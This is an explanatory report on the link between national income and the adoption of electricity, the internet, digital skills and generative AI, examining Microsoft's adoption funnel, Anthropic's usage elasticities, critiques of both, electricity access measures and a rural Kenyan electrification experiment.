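# National Income and the Adoption of Electricity, the Internet, Digital Skills and Generative AI

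## The four-stage comparison and the claim it makes

The four-stage comparison relates access to electricity, internet use, digital skills and generative AI use to how rich a country is. It comes from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. Microsoft has since reused the comparison in its reports on AI use around the world to explain why people in poorer countries use AI less.

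The measure of national income is gross domestic product (GDP) per capita, the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year divided by its population. It varies widely in the researchers' data, which include Burundi at $193 and Ireland at $103,888. Because it is an average, two countries with the same GDP per capita can distribute income quite differently.

Adoption is the share of a population that has or uses a technology. For electricity, that means having access, and for AI, it means having used a product within a given period. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to a request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known example. Misra and colleagues also counted 18 other tools, including Google Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, the image generator Midjourney, and Russian and Chinese assistants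 such as GigaChat and ERNIE Bot.

### The chart and the word "funnel"

The main purpose of the 2025 paper was to introduce a new statistic, and the comparison was something of a by-product. Until then, most country figures on AI use came from surveys, counts of companies or rough proxies. The World Bank had an estimate from web traffic, but it covered only internet users and so left out about a third of the world's people. Electricity and internet figures are shares of whole populations, so comparing AI with them required a figure of roughly the same kind. The new statistic, AI User Share, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in an economy who use generative AI. The researchers calculate it from anonymised usage data from Windows computers, then scale it to allow for phones and for people without a computer. They published it for 147 economies, a term they use for any country or territory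 with its own statistics.

The chart plots adoption against GDP per capita, with a trend for each of the four technologies. The electricity data come from a 2023 progress report by five international agencies, and the internet data from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The researchers had no direct count of people with digital skills, so they used a proxy, the Digital Adoption Index, which the World Bank built for its 2016 *World Development Report*. The measure of AI adoption is AI User Share. Adoption of all four rises with income, and it is highest for electricity, followed by the internet, digital skills and AI.

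Misra and colleagues wrote that electricity, internet access, digital skills and AI use "can be considered a funnel", in which each stage loses some of the people who reached the one before. Marketers use the word for the path from seeing an advertisement to entering a shop to buying something. The researchers reasoned that "it is difficult to use AI without having basic digital skills", and that those skills are unlikely where people have no internet connection and less likely still where they have no electricity. From the gap between the two lowest trends, they concluded only that AI use has a long way to go before it is as common as digital skills.

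Others at Microsoft put the idea more forcefully in the *AI Diffusion Report*, also from 2025. The report, by the company's AI Economy Institute, called electricity, the internet, digital skills, data centres and language "essential building blocks" of AI. It described AI as resting on three earlier general-purpose technologies (electricity, connectivity and computing), and estimated that about half of humanity, close to four billion people, did not yet have what a person needs to use AI.

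### The version for the Global North and the Global South

Most readers now see the funnel in a version that has no income axis. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) divides the world into two groups and gives each group one figure per stage. The Global North is the rich industrial countries, such as the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand. The Global South is the developing countries, which make up most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia, according to a September 2026 account of Microsoft's figures by the Thai news site RYT9.

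| Stage | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet use | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Generative AI use, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Of every 100 people in the South, about 89 have electricity, 66 go online and 48 have digital skills. The electricity and internet rows are shares of the whole population, while the AI row is a share of people aged 15 to 64. For the skills row, Microsoft replaced the World Bank's index, used in the 2025 chart, with ITU data on internet users with basic information and data literacy skills.

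Microsoft used the table to explain why the North's lead over the South in AI use had grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 points by the first quarter of 2026. It attributed the increase to "limited access to reliable electricity, internet connectivity, and digital skills" in the South. For the second quarter of 2026, RYT9 reported AI use of 28.8% in the North, 16.2% in the South and 18.8% worldwide.

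### Five premises

Microsoft's publications nowhere set the claim out as an argument. Taken apart, it comes to five premises:

1. Adoption at every stage rises with income.
2. Each stage needs the one before.
3. So the users at each stage are a subset of the users at the stage before.
4. The drop-off at a stage, meaning the share of people lost between it and the stage before, shows what holds people back.
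5. So filling the earlier stages will raise AI use.

Misra and colleagues found that use of all four technologies correlates highly with GDP per capita, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 for AI. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings, and it would be 1 if countries ranked in the same order by income and by AI use. AI use rises more slowly with income among rich countries, most of which fall between 25% and 45%. Microsoft reported that the gap widens most sharply in countries with a GDP per capita below $20,000. These comparisons between countries don't show whether richer people within a country take up AI sooner than poorer people.

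The premise that each stage needs the one before can be stated more or less strongly. "Difficult" and "unlikely", the words in the 2025 paper, leave room for exceptions, while "essential building blocks" leaves less. The weaker version treats the earlier stage as a help, and the stronger treats it as a prerequisite, without which nobody can reach the next stage. Good eyesight makes a phone easier to use, for example, but a signal is a prerequisite for making a call. The funnel in its full form depends on prerequisites, since some people will skip a stage that merely helps.

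If each stage is a prerequisite for the next, the groups are nested, so everyone who uses AI has digital skills, everyone with digital skills is online, and everyone online has electricity. The percentages in the table do not establish this on their own. In the South, 65.7 of every 100 people go online, and the shares for electricity and the internet would be the same whether all of them had electricity or as many as 11.1 of them had none. Different organisations count the different stages, and the data do not track the same people across stages, so the nesting is mostly an inference. The exception is the step from the internet to digital skills in the 2026 version, where the ITU measure counts internet users who have the skills, so the nesting holds by definition.

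The conversion rate is adoption at one stage divided by adoption at the stage before, and the drop-off is one minus that rate. In the South, 65.7 divided by 88.9 is about 74%, so the drop-off between electricity and the internet is about 26%. If the groups are nested, so that everyone online also has electricity, that 26% is the share of people with electricity who are not online, and it makes sense to ask what stopped them. Otherwise, it only compares two national totals.

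The premise that the drop-off shows what holds people back is a claim about cause. Misra and colleagues supported it with a calculation. From their estimates for 111 economies, they took the 15 where the smallest share of people used the internet. AI User Share averaged 9% in these 15, against 17% across the full set. They then divided each economy's AI User Share by the share of its people who are online, to estimate AI use among the connected population. Zambia's figure rose from 12% to 34%, and Pakistan's from 10% to 33%. On this measure, AI use was higher in the 15 than in the other economies, at 23% against 20%. They took this as strong evidence that "the primary barrier to wider AI use in these nations is access", and that the people already online there do not lack interest. They also compared their estimates with Google searches for ChatGPT, which were unusually common in Sri Lanka,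 Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, and read the pattern as further evidence of unmet demand.

They therefore advised governments and international organisations that want more people to use AI to give priority to digital infrastructure, affordable internet access and digital literacy, since better and cheaper access "could unlock significant latent demand". They cautioned that the people who come online next may have weaker skills or poorer connections than those who came first, and may take up AI more slowly. Microsoft repeated the advice in 2026 without the caution, warning that the benefits of generative AI will stay uneven until the gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills close. This last premise is the only forecast among the five. The table compares countries at different levels of income at one point in time, while the forecast concerns what happens within one country when more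 of its people get electricity, go online or learn to use a computer.

Six economies are useful for testing the argument. In the 2025 data, GDP per capita is $1,952 in Kenya, $2,481 in India, $4,456 in Jordan, $10,295 in Brazil, $33,509 in Spain and $33,767 in Japan. These economies cover most of the income range over which the four trends rise, and they include two pairs whose AI use differs in ways that income would not predict. Misra and colleagues put AI User Share at 25.4% in Jordan and 15.6% in Brazil, although Jordan has less than half of Brazil's GDP per capita. They put it at 16.7% in Japan and 39.7% in Spain, although the two countries are almost equally rich.

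## What it means for adoption to rise with income

AI use closely follows income across all the economies in the 2025 data, yet it differs widely between Spain and Japan, which are almost equally rich. Both can be true because "rises with income" can describe how countries rank or how large the gaps between them are, and statisticians measure the two differently.

### Order, slope and elasticity

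Spearman's correlation coefficient depends only on how the countries rank. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the countries by income and again by AI use, finds the difference d between each country's two ranks, and adds up the squared differences. For n countries without ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

From poorest to richest, the six example economies are Kenya, India, Jordan, Brazil, Spain and Japan. From lowest to highest AI use, they are Kenya, India, Brazil, Japan, Jordan and Spain. Kenya and India hold the same place in both lists, Brazil and Spain each shift by one place, and Jordan and Japan each by two. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so the coefficient is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71.

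In the full data, Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83, and they put the probability of one that strong arising by chance at less than one in a million. The square of 0.83 is 0.69, so income rank accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in AI rank. But the correlation does not measure how much more AI a richer country uses, because it depends only on the order of the countries. It would still be 0.83 if AI use in the United Arab Emirates, already the highest, were 90% instead of 59%.

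Misra and colleagues used a log-linear trend, in which adoption rises by the same number of percentage points each time income doubles. India has a GDP per capita of $2,481 and an AI User Share of 14.23%, while Germany has $54,343 and 26.53%. German income is 21.9 times India's, or about four and a half doublings, and the two countries' AI use differs by 12.3 points. A log-linear trend through these two points therefore rises by about 2.8 points per doubling. On that trend, a 2.8-point increase corresponds to an extra $2,481 per person in India and an extra $54,343 in Germany. If the horizontal axis shows ordinary dollars, the trend rises steeply at first and then more slowly, even though the gain per doubling stays the same.

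Income elasticity is the percentage by which adoption is higher where GDP per capita is 1% higher. If the elasticity is 0.7 and 10% of people in one country use AI, then about 10.07% will use it in a country that is 1% richer. In a country twice as rich, adoption will be 2^0.7, or about 1.62, times as high. An elasticity below 1 means that adoption rises less than in proportion to income. The elasticity between two countries is the logarithm of the ratio of their adoption rates divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their incomes.

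### Why old technologies look flat and young ones steep

Adoption cannot exceed 100%. If everyone in a country with a GDP per capita of $30,000 has electricity, a country with $90,000 cannot have a higher rate, so the curve of adoption against income is flat between them, however much income mattered in earlier decades. A technology that only a fifth of people use in the first country could still be much more common in the second.

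Access to electricity is 1.1 times as high in the Global North as in the Global South, while AI use was 1.8 times as high in the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't prove that AI depends more on income than electricity does. Technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to take them up. If rich countries start earlier, the gap between rich and poor countries widens and then closes, so a single chart shows each technology at a different stage of this process.

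AI use levelled off among rich countries in 2025, with most between 25% and 45%, too far below the 100% limit for that limit to be the cause. Misra and colleagues suggested a potential ceiling "given current conditions". Part of the levelling off occurs because a log-linear trend flattens when plotted against income in dollars. Income was also only weakly related to AI use among the richer countries. AI User Share was 26.3% in the United States and 25.4% in Bulgaria, although American GDP per capita was five times as high.

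Adoption in rich countries has since risen past the supposed ceiling, so the level near 40% seen in 2025 was not a fixed limit on demand. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft put Norway at 48.6%, Ireland at 48.4% and France at 47.8%. *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (Rakt, 2026) gives 49.6% for France in the second quarter, compared with 40.9% in the 2025 table. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which were outliers at about 59% in 2025, reached 73.3% and 64.3%, according to RYT9.

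### Claude use across countries and US states

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has estimated an income elasticity directly. For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, it took a random sample of one million conversations and divided each country's share of them by its share of people aged 15 to 64. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Israel scored 7.00, the United States 3.62, Germany 1.84 and India 0.27. India had 7.2% of the conversations, so its score implies that it had about 27% of the working-age people in the comparison.

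Anthropic then compared the scores with GDP per working-age person in countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. It found an elasticity of 0.69, and income accounted for about 71% of the variation in use between countries.

Among US states the elasticity was higher, at 1.8, but income accounted for less than half of the variation, so a state could lie far above or below the trend even though the trend was steep. The District of Columbia scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, compared with 2.13 for California and 1.58 for New York. Anthropic guessed that the mix of jobs in each state explained the rest of the variation, noting that people in the District often used Claude to edit documents and search for information.

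The next edition, Anthropic (2026), supported that guess. Using conversations from November 2025, it again found an income elasticity of 0.7 across countries. Among the states, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use. Where that share was 1% higher, use per person was 0.36% higher.

Anthropic's latest estimate of the elasticity is still the 0.7 from January 2026. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported on concentration instead, using conversations from February 2026. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%, so use became slightly more concentrated in the leading countries. Among US states it became less concentrated, and the share of the top five fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) found one measure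 that falls with income. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people in high-income countries put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than other respondents did.

### Does one elasticity fit every country?

In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (January 2026), Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project argued that using a single elasticity obscures large differences between income groups. Strauss divided the 114 countries in Anthropic's data into three groups of 38 by income and estimated elasticities of 0.76 for the low-income group, 0.44 for the middle-income group and 0.63 for the high-income group. The highest is about 1.7 times the lowest, which Strauss rounds to twofold.

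Strauss also thought Anthropic was too confident in its overall estimate. Anthropic gave a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.61 to 0.77. Strauss got 0.33 to 0.74 using partial pooling, which lets each group have its own slope but pulls the slopes towards a common average. An accompanying essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), added that income accounts for only about 17% of the variation among middle-income countries.

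The 17% is less damaging than it seems, because income explains less of the variation within any narrow band of incomes. Countries in the band have similar incomes but still differ as much in other ways. Age, for instance, explains most of the differences in height among all children but few of those among nine-year-olds.

The elasticity of 0.44 is a better objection, since narrowing the band doesn't by itself lower the slope. But it is a rough estimate. With 37 countries (the essay left out the Seychelles) and 17% of the variation explained, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which includes both Anthropic's 0.69 and a very weak relation. The essay also mentions that partial pooling was "very strong", which usually happens when the data contain little evidence that the groups really differ.

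A flatter slope also does not support Strauss's claim that middle-income countries adopt AI "beyond what their wealth would predict". The slope measures how use differs between richer and poorer countries within the group, not whether the group's average use is higher than expected. The essay's own figures also count against the idea that these countries are catching up. Between August and November 2025, median use grew by 14% in middle-income countries, compared with 22% in low-income and 26% in high-income ones.

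The essay mistakenly criticizes Anthropic for not removing the Seychelles, whose score was many times higher than that of any similar country. Anthropic's January report states that it excluded the Seychelles from all geographic analyses because much of the traffic from there was abusive.

Strauss makes a stronger case about what the 0.7 measures. Claude is one product in a market that ChatGPT leads outside China, so a low score may mean only that people prefer a competitor. The country scores also cover only Anthropic's consumer service, where 46% of use is for work. They leave out businesses that build Claude into their own software, where the figure is 74%. Strauss's essay also objected to a *Financial Times* headline that warned about inequality based on the report. Greater use in rich countries widens the gap in living standards only if use raises output, and Anthropic's regression did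 not estimate whether it does.

### An elasticity from Microsoft's table

Microsoft's 2025 table allows the same calculation with a different measure of AI use. The results depend heavily on which two economies one compares.

| Pair | Ratio of incomes | Ratio of AI User Share | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany to India | 21.9 | 1.86 | 0.20 |
| Germany to Kenya | 27.8 | 3.39 | 0.37 |
| India to Kenya | 1.27 | 1.82 | 2.49 |
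| Brazil to Jordan | 2.31 | 0.61 | −0.58 |

India's income is only 27% higher than Kenya's, and dividing an ordinary gap in AI use by such a small difference gives a very large elasticity. Brazil is richer than Jordan but uses less AI, so the elasticity between them is negative. A line always fits two points exactly, so comparing two countries can't distinguish a general pattern from the peculiarities of either country. Researchers therefore estimate elasticities from many countries at once, as Anthropic did.

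However, the choice of pair doesn't fully explain why the first two results fall so far short of 0.7. Anthropic's scores for Germany and India are 1.84 and 0.27, a ratio of 6.8. With the same incomes as in the table, that gives an elasticity of about 0.62, compared with 0.20 on the other measure for the same two countries.

The main difference is that Microsoft estimates how many people use AI, while Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who asks one question a week and someone who works with an assistant all day can each count as one user, but they have very different numbers of conversations. Conversations per person equal users per person multiplied by conversations per user, so the elasticity of the first is the sum of the elasticities of the other two. If both measures covered the same products, elasticities of 0.20 for users and 0.62 for conversations would imply an elasticity of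 0.42 for conversations per user. The average German user would then have about 3.7 times as many conversations as the average Indian user.

That figure is only an illustration, because the two measures do not cover the same products. Indians may use AI heavily but choose ChatGPT over Claude. The 100% limit also compresses Microsoft's measure, because no country can have more than 1.7 times Singapore's 2025 share, while conversations per person have no upper limit. Anyone who quotes an income elasticity for AI therefore needs to state whether it refers to people or volume, and for which products.

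### Economies with the same income

A simple way to test how much income matters is to compare economies with similar incomes. Misra and colleagues' table includes several with a GDP per capita close to $33,500 and several more around $4,000.

| Economy | GDP per capita | AI User Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $33,767 | 16.7% |
| Kuwait | $33,730 | 17.7% |
| South Korea | $33,121 | 25.9% |
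| Spain | $33,509 | 39.7% |
| Iran | $4,466 | 9.6% |
| Jordan | $4,456 | 25.4% |
| Sri Lanka | $3,828 | 6.2% |
| Philippines | $3,805 | 17.1% |

Spain's share is 2.4 times Japan's. At an elasticity of 0.37, the higher of the two results for Germany, a gap that large would require a tenfold difference in income. But Spain and Japan seem unusual among the table's economies at this income. Czechia, Slovenia, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, all with a GDP per capita between $31,500 and $32,700, have shares between 23.7% and 26.4%, close to South Korea's.

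The gap between Iran and Jordan is equally wide but less reliable. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft receives limited usage data from Iran, so Iran's figure of 9.6% may be incomplete. Comparing Sri Lanka with the Philippines is safer because neither has that warning. Their incomes differ by $23, and AI use is almost three times as high in the Philippines.

Claude use also varies widely among countries with equal incomes. South Korea scored 3.73 on Anthropic's index in September 2025, twice Japan's 1.86. Kuwait was in the bottom group of countries with recorded use, all of which scored 0.36 or less, so people in South Korea used Claude at least ten times as much as people in Kuwait. Income cannot explain any of these differences, and because they appear in two independent datasets, errors in Microsoft's estimates probably don't explain all of them.

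### Three explanations for the correlation

Income may raise adoption because people with more money can more easily afford a computer, an internet connection and a subscription, and because richer economies have more of the office work in which AI is useful. Anthropic offered the greater amount of office work and better internet connections as explanations for its own results.

Adoption may raise income. This effect cannot explain much of the pattern for AI in 2025, because ChatGPT was less than three years old and Germany was richer than Kenya long before its release. Electricity and the internet have had decades to affect output, so it is harder to tell from a chart whether adoption raises income or income raises adoption. Economists have therefore tested the effect of adoption on income using a randomised electrification programme in Kenya and the arrival of submarine internet cables.

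A third factor, such as schooling, may raise both income and AI use. People with more schooling tend to earn more, and they may also find more uses for a tool that works through written requests. If schooling fully explained the link, a country that became rich without better schools would use no more AI than before. Kuwait, which is rich from oil and low on both schooling and AI use, seems to fit. But the United Arab Emirates also exports oil and has the highest AI use in the world, so comparing the two countries doesn't show whether schooling explains the link.

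Part of the correlation may come from the method, because Microsoft scales its estimates by how many people have computers, which also rises with income.

To separate such explanations, researchers control for other factors, which means comparing places that are alike in every measured respect but one. Anthropic tried this for US states in its January 2026 report. It estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand users' requests, and found that states with higher estimates used Claude more. The relation disappeared once Anthropic controlled for GDP and for other features of the conversations. Anthropic concluded that education might be a proxy for economic development, and wrote that it did not know whether income or education was "truly driving adoption". The measure describes people who already use Claude, so it is at best an indirect guide to schooling in the whole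 population.

Strauss reached a firmer conclusion, that education, English proficiency, infrastructure and regulation are already driving adoption in middle-income countries, so these countries need not wait to become richer. But Strauss's regressions include only income, so they can show that it leaves much of the variation among those countries unexplained, but not what explains the rest.

The explanations have different policy implications. If income itself raises adoption, economic growth will spread AI even if governments do nothing else. If schooling raises both income and adoption, growth without better schools will raise adoption less than expected, and better schools may increase AI use before incomes rise. The funnel implies a third approach, improving access to electricity, the internet and digital skills, but a correlation between income and adoption cannot show whether this would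 work.

Changes within a country are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because much about a country stays the same from year to year. By the second quarter of 2026, AI use had reached 40.6% in South Korea and 24.7% in Japan, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures. Use had risen by almost 15 percentage points in South Korea and 8 in Japan in little more than a year, far more than any change in income in that time could explain. Microsoft attributed part of Japan's increase to AI systems improving in languages other than English.

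## Electricity: a connection, a reliable supply and actual use

In most countries nearly everyone has access to electricity, the first stage of adoption, so the access rate does little to distinguish them. Countries differ far more in how many hours a day the power is on and how much electricity people use, which the access rate doesn't measure.

### What counts as access

The World Bank's indicator sets a low threshold for access to electricity. Our World in Data's *Access to electricity (% of population)* (2026) defines access as a supply that can, for four hours a day, provide a little light and either charge a phone or run a radio. The same series appears in Tracking SDG7, the yearly report that supplied the electricity data for Microsoft's 2025 chart. The World Bank and four other agencies publish the report to track progress toward the United Nations goal of modern energy for all by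 2030.

The figures are rougher than the definition suggests. Tracking SDG7's *Access to Electricity* (2024) explains that only about 20 countries had surveys detailed enough to apply a minimum level of service. Elsewhere, the figures come from household surveys that record access only as yes or no. According to Tracking SDG7's *Methodology*, a statistical model fills in the years without a survey, partly from regional trends, and every high-income country is assumed to have 100% access. The figures for Japan and Spain are therefore assumptions, though surely close to the truth.

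### Who has it and who does not

According to the *Access to Electricity* chapter in the June 2026 edition of *Tracking SDG7*, 91.9% of the world's population had access to electricity in 2024, and 655 million people did not. Of those without access, 563 million lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, where little more than half of the population had electricity. About a third of the world's people without access lived in Nigeria (87 million), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (85 million) and Ethiopia (57 million). Access rates were lowest in South Sudan (5%), Chad (13%) and Malawi (16%). Worldwide, access was 98% in urban areas and 85% in rural areas.

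The share of people worldwide with electricity rose by 0.70 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2020, but by only 0.35 points a year between 2020 and 2024. According to SEforALL (2026), an organisation that campaigns for universal energy access, 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by just 11.5 million because population growth offset most of the gain. Progress may since have sped up in Africa, the region that matters most, where Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues (2026) report that a record number of people gained access in 2025.

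Among the six example economies, only Kenya has a large gap left to close.

| Economy | GDP per capita | Access to electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $1,952 | 77.0% (2024) |
| India | $2,481 | 99.5% (2023) |
| Jordan | $4,456 | over 99% |
| Brazil | $10,295 | over 99% |
| Spain | $33,509 | 100% (assumed) |
| Japan | $33,767 | 100% (assumed) |

The Indian figure comes from Data For India's *Access to electricity*, which puts the rate in 2000 at about 60%. Access grew even faster in Kenya, by 4.14 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2024, which implies a rate of about 19% in 2010.

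### The income curve

Access to electricity rises steeply with income among poor countries and then levels off at 100%. India is 27% richer than Kenya and has 29% more access, an elasticity of about 1.07. Spain is more than 13 times as rich as India, but the elasticity between them is about 0.002. A single elasticity would therefore mean little.

A simple correlation is also a poor guide to how income relates to electricity access, because it measures how closely countries follow a straight line. Access rises sharply with income and then levels off, so the correlation can be low even if income matters a great deal in poor countries. Lumistats' *Correlation Explorer*, which uses World Bank data, gives a coefficient of only 0.33 between GDP per capita and access across 207 countries in 2022, and describes the link as weak. The levelling off is also partly an artefact, since the statisticians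 assign 100% access to rich countries in advance.

Tracking SDG7 is a better guide to where the curve levels off. About 75% of countries reached universal access only after becoming upper-middle-income or high-income countries. The World Bank's upper-middle category starts at a national income of roughly $4,500 per person, close to Jordan's level. Countries that reached universal access before 1990 mostly did so as a by-product of industrialisation. They first built grids for factories and cities, then started household programmes, which usually took another five to eight years.

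Several countries have since reached near-universal access while much poorer. In Bangladesh, the share of people with electricity rose from under 15% in 1991 to 99% in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *In the last 30 years, almost everybody in Bangladesh gained access*. Cambodia went from about 31% in 2010 to 99% in 2024. Tracking SDG7 attributes such progress to governments that aimed to connect households from the start, subsidised connections and used solar power where the grid would have cost too much. Kenya connected another 20% of its population with off-grid solar between 2015 and 2023, so small solar systems may account for about a quarter of its 77% access rate.

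Policy can therefore largely substitute for national income, but who goes without electricity still depends on household income. In Kenya in 2018, 79% of the richest fifth of households had electricity, compared with 41% of the poorest fifth. In Zambia that year, the figures were 94% and 7%. In Cambodia, which was close to full coverage in 2017, they were 99% and 93%. Worldwide, only 22% of the households still without electricity could afford the monthly fee for the most basic solar home system.

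### Levels of service

The World Bank's *Beyond Connections* (ESMAP, 2015) set out the Multi-Tier Framework, a graded alternative to the yes-or-no count of access. It rates a household's supply from Tier 0 to Tier 5 on seven attributes: capacity, hours of supply, reliability, voltage quality, affordability, legality and safety. Tracking SDG7 treats Tier 1 as the minimum for access.

The table gives the main thresholds. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on most electricity bills, is 1,000 watt-hours.

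| Minimum supply | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3 W | 50 W | 200 W | 800 W | 2,000 W |
| Energy per day | 12 Wh | 200 Wh | 1,000 Wh | 3,400 Wh | 8,200 Wh |
| Hours per day | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 23 |
| Hours per evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most cuts per week | no limit | no limit | no limit | 14 | 3, under 2 hours in total |

A household's overall tier is its lowest tier on any attribute, under the rule Rahman and Koo set out in *Papua New Guinea* for their survey of that country. A connection that could run an electric cooker still rates as Tier 1 if the power comes on for only one hour in the evening.

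Tier 5, the top tier, supplies almost 700 times as much energy per day as Tier 1, but a person at either tier counts the same toward the access rate. In *The Multi-Tier Framework for Energy Access*, Angelou, Kersey and colleagues reviewed 29 surveys from 27 countries between 2016 and 2025 and found that many connected households do not get high-quality service.

Even the tiers can overstate the quality of a supply. Energy for Growth Hub's *3 ways the Multi Tier Framework could better capture the nature* (2025) examined informal settlements in Kampala, Uganda, and criticized the framework for treating legality as a yes-or-no matter, which obscures the many ways people there get power. Tracking SDG7 describes some of them, such as sharing a landlord's meter or buying from a reseller who taps the grid, and notes that these arrangements limit how much electricity people can get and afford.

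The tiers also describe how much electricity a household could use, which may be much more than it does use. Consumption is a third measure, and it keeps rising with income long after access has reached 100%. Energy for Growth Hub's *High-Income Low-Energy Countries Don’t Exist* (2024) plots electricity use per person against income and finds no rich country that uses little. India, for example, has 99.5% access. Data For India reports that the country used about 1.4 million gigawatt-hours in 2024, a quarter of it in more than 300 million homes. That is at most about 3.2 kilowatt-hours per home per day, slightly less than a Tier 4 supply must be able to deliver.

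### Two hard cases

A household with a solar lamp that can also charge a phone meets the World Bank's definition of electricity access if the lamp gives enough light for four hours a day. Many such products fall short and provide what Tracking SDG7 calls partial Tier 1 service. A survey with a yes-or-no question may count the same household as having electricity or as lacking it.

It is unclear how many people this affects. The World Bank estimates that off-grid solar products gave 449 million people Tier 1 or Tier 2 service in 2024. The International Renewable Energy Agency, which counts only quality-verified systems used by people off the grid, puts the number at 31 million. Much of the difference arises because the World Bank includes products from more companies and products that households on the grid buy as a backup.

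The lamp may supply enough electricity to use AI, because a chatbot runs in a data centre and the phone only has to send a request and display the answer. A typical smartphone battery holds 15 to 20 watt-hours, so the Tier 1 minimum of 12 watt-hours a day would charge it about every two days, with a little left for light. The family would also need a smartphone, a signal and money for data. A laptop draws about 50 watts, which Tier 1 cannot supply but Tier 2 can for four hours a day.

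The second household has a grid connection that fails every day, but the access rate still counts it in full. Under the Multi-Tier Framework, Tier 4 allows at most two cuts a day, so a third drops the household to Tier 3. If the power is on for only six hours a day, it drops to Tier 2. The household could use AI on a laptop as well as a phone, since both have batteries that can last through a cut, but a home internet router would lose power, and the local mobile mast might too.

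Both households could therefore use AI, and the one with the grid connection could use it for more kinds of work. The access rate cannot show whether people can adopt AI without ever getting a grid connection.

### The experiment in rural Kenya

If electricity leads people to adopt other technologies, households should buy and use more of them after getting a connection. Comparing connected with unconnected households cannot test this, because connected households tend to be richer already. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) avoided this problem in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* by randomly varying the price of a connection.

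Kenya had extended its grid quickly, and by the time of the study most rural households lived close enough to a power line to connect, but few had done so. The standard price of a connection was $398, and most people in these areas had an annual income below $1,000. Tracking SDG7 reports that connection fees and the cost of indoor wiring also keep use low in Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda, where only 31% to 38% of households in areas with a grid use it.

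The economists worked with Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority and the national utility, Kenya Power. Their sample was 2,289 households without electricity in 150 communities. Half of the communities were a control group that faced the standard price. The economists offered each of the other communities one of three discounts for a limited time.

| Price of a connection | Discount | Households that connected |
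|---|---|---|
| $398 | none | about 1% |
| $284 | 29% | about 7% |
| $171 | 57% | about 24% |
| Free | 100% | about 95% |

Demand was far lower than policymakers had expected. Almost all households accepted a free connection, but about seven in ten would accept one only if it cost less than $171. Kenya Power put the cost of supplying a connection at $1,435. Lee and colleagues estimated that households together valued being connected at only about a fifth of the construction cost, even when a whole community joined at once and the cost per household was lowest.

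They then compared the groups about 16 and 32 months after connection. Because discounts had been assigned at random, any consistent difference between the groups should reflect the connections. They found no meaningful effect on economic, health or educational outcomes. J-PAL's *The Impact of Subsidies on the Demand for Electrification in Rural Kenya*, a summary by a research network specialising in randomised trials, reports no change in households' assets, spending, health or children's test scores. Newly connected households also used very little electricity.

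The economists discuss several reasons for caution. Some households may have wanted a connection but been unable to borrow the money before the offer expired. That could explain the low take-up at $171, but not the lack of benefits among households that paid nothing. Power cuts could explain both, since an unreliable supply would reduce what people will pay and what they gain. The effects may also take longer than 32 months to appear. Tracking SDG7 notes that people can take five to ten years or more to start using a new supply to earn money.

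In the communities with free connections, the first stage of the funnel went from almost empty to almost full, but households did not go on to acquire more assets. This is some evidence against the forecast that filling an earlier stage will raise the later ones. A family that cannot afford a television after getting electricity is unlikely to buy a computer. This suggests that low income limits both connection and later purchases, and that a subsidy covering the cost of connection does little to help with those purchases.

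A household may need electricity and still lack the money to use it, so the experiment does not show that electricity is unnecessary. It also did not test AI, which did not exist in its present form when the economists ran their surveys. The cheapest way to use AI is on a phone, and people in rural Kenya could already charge their phones at a neighbour's house, so a new connection changes less for phone owners than for anyone who wants a computer.

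## Internet use: coverage, cost and the people who stay offline

To use AI, a family that can charge a phone also needs a signal, a phone that can go online and money for data. Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network, so coverage is not the main obstacle.

### What counts as using the internet

The internet figures in Microsoft's comparison come from the ITU indicator "individuals using the Internet", which counts anyone who has gone online in the last three months, from any place and on any device. Someone who watched one video on a borrowed phone ten weeks ago counts the same as an office worker who is online all day.

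Several other measures are easy to confuse with internet use. Network coverage is the share of people who live within reach of a signal, and ITU (2026) puts it at 97% worldwide for 3G or better. Subscriptions count lines and SIM cards, so a person with two SIM cards counts twice and a family sharing one phone counts once. Phone ownership includes phones that only make calls and send texts. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, but only 32% of the population uses the internet.

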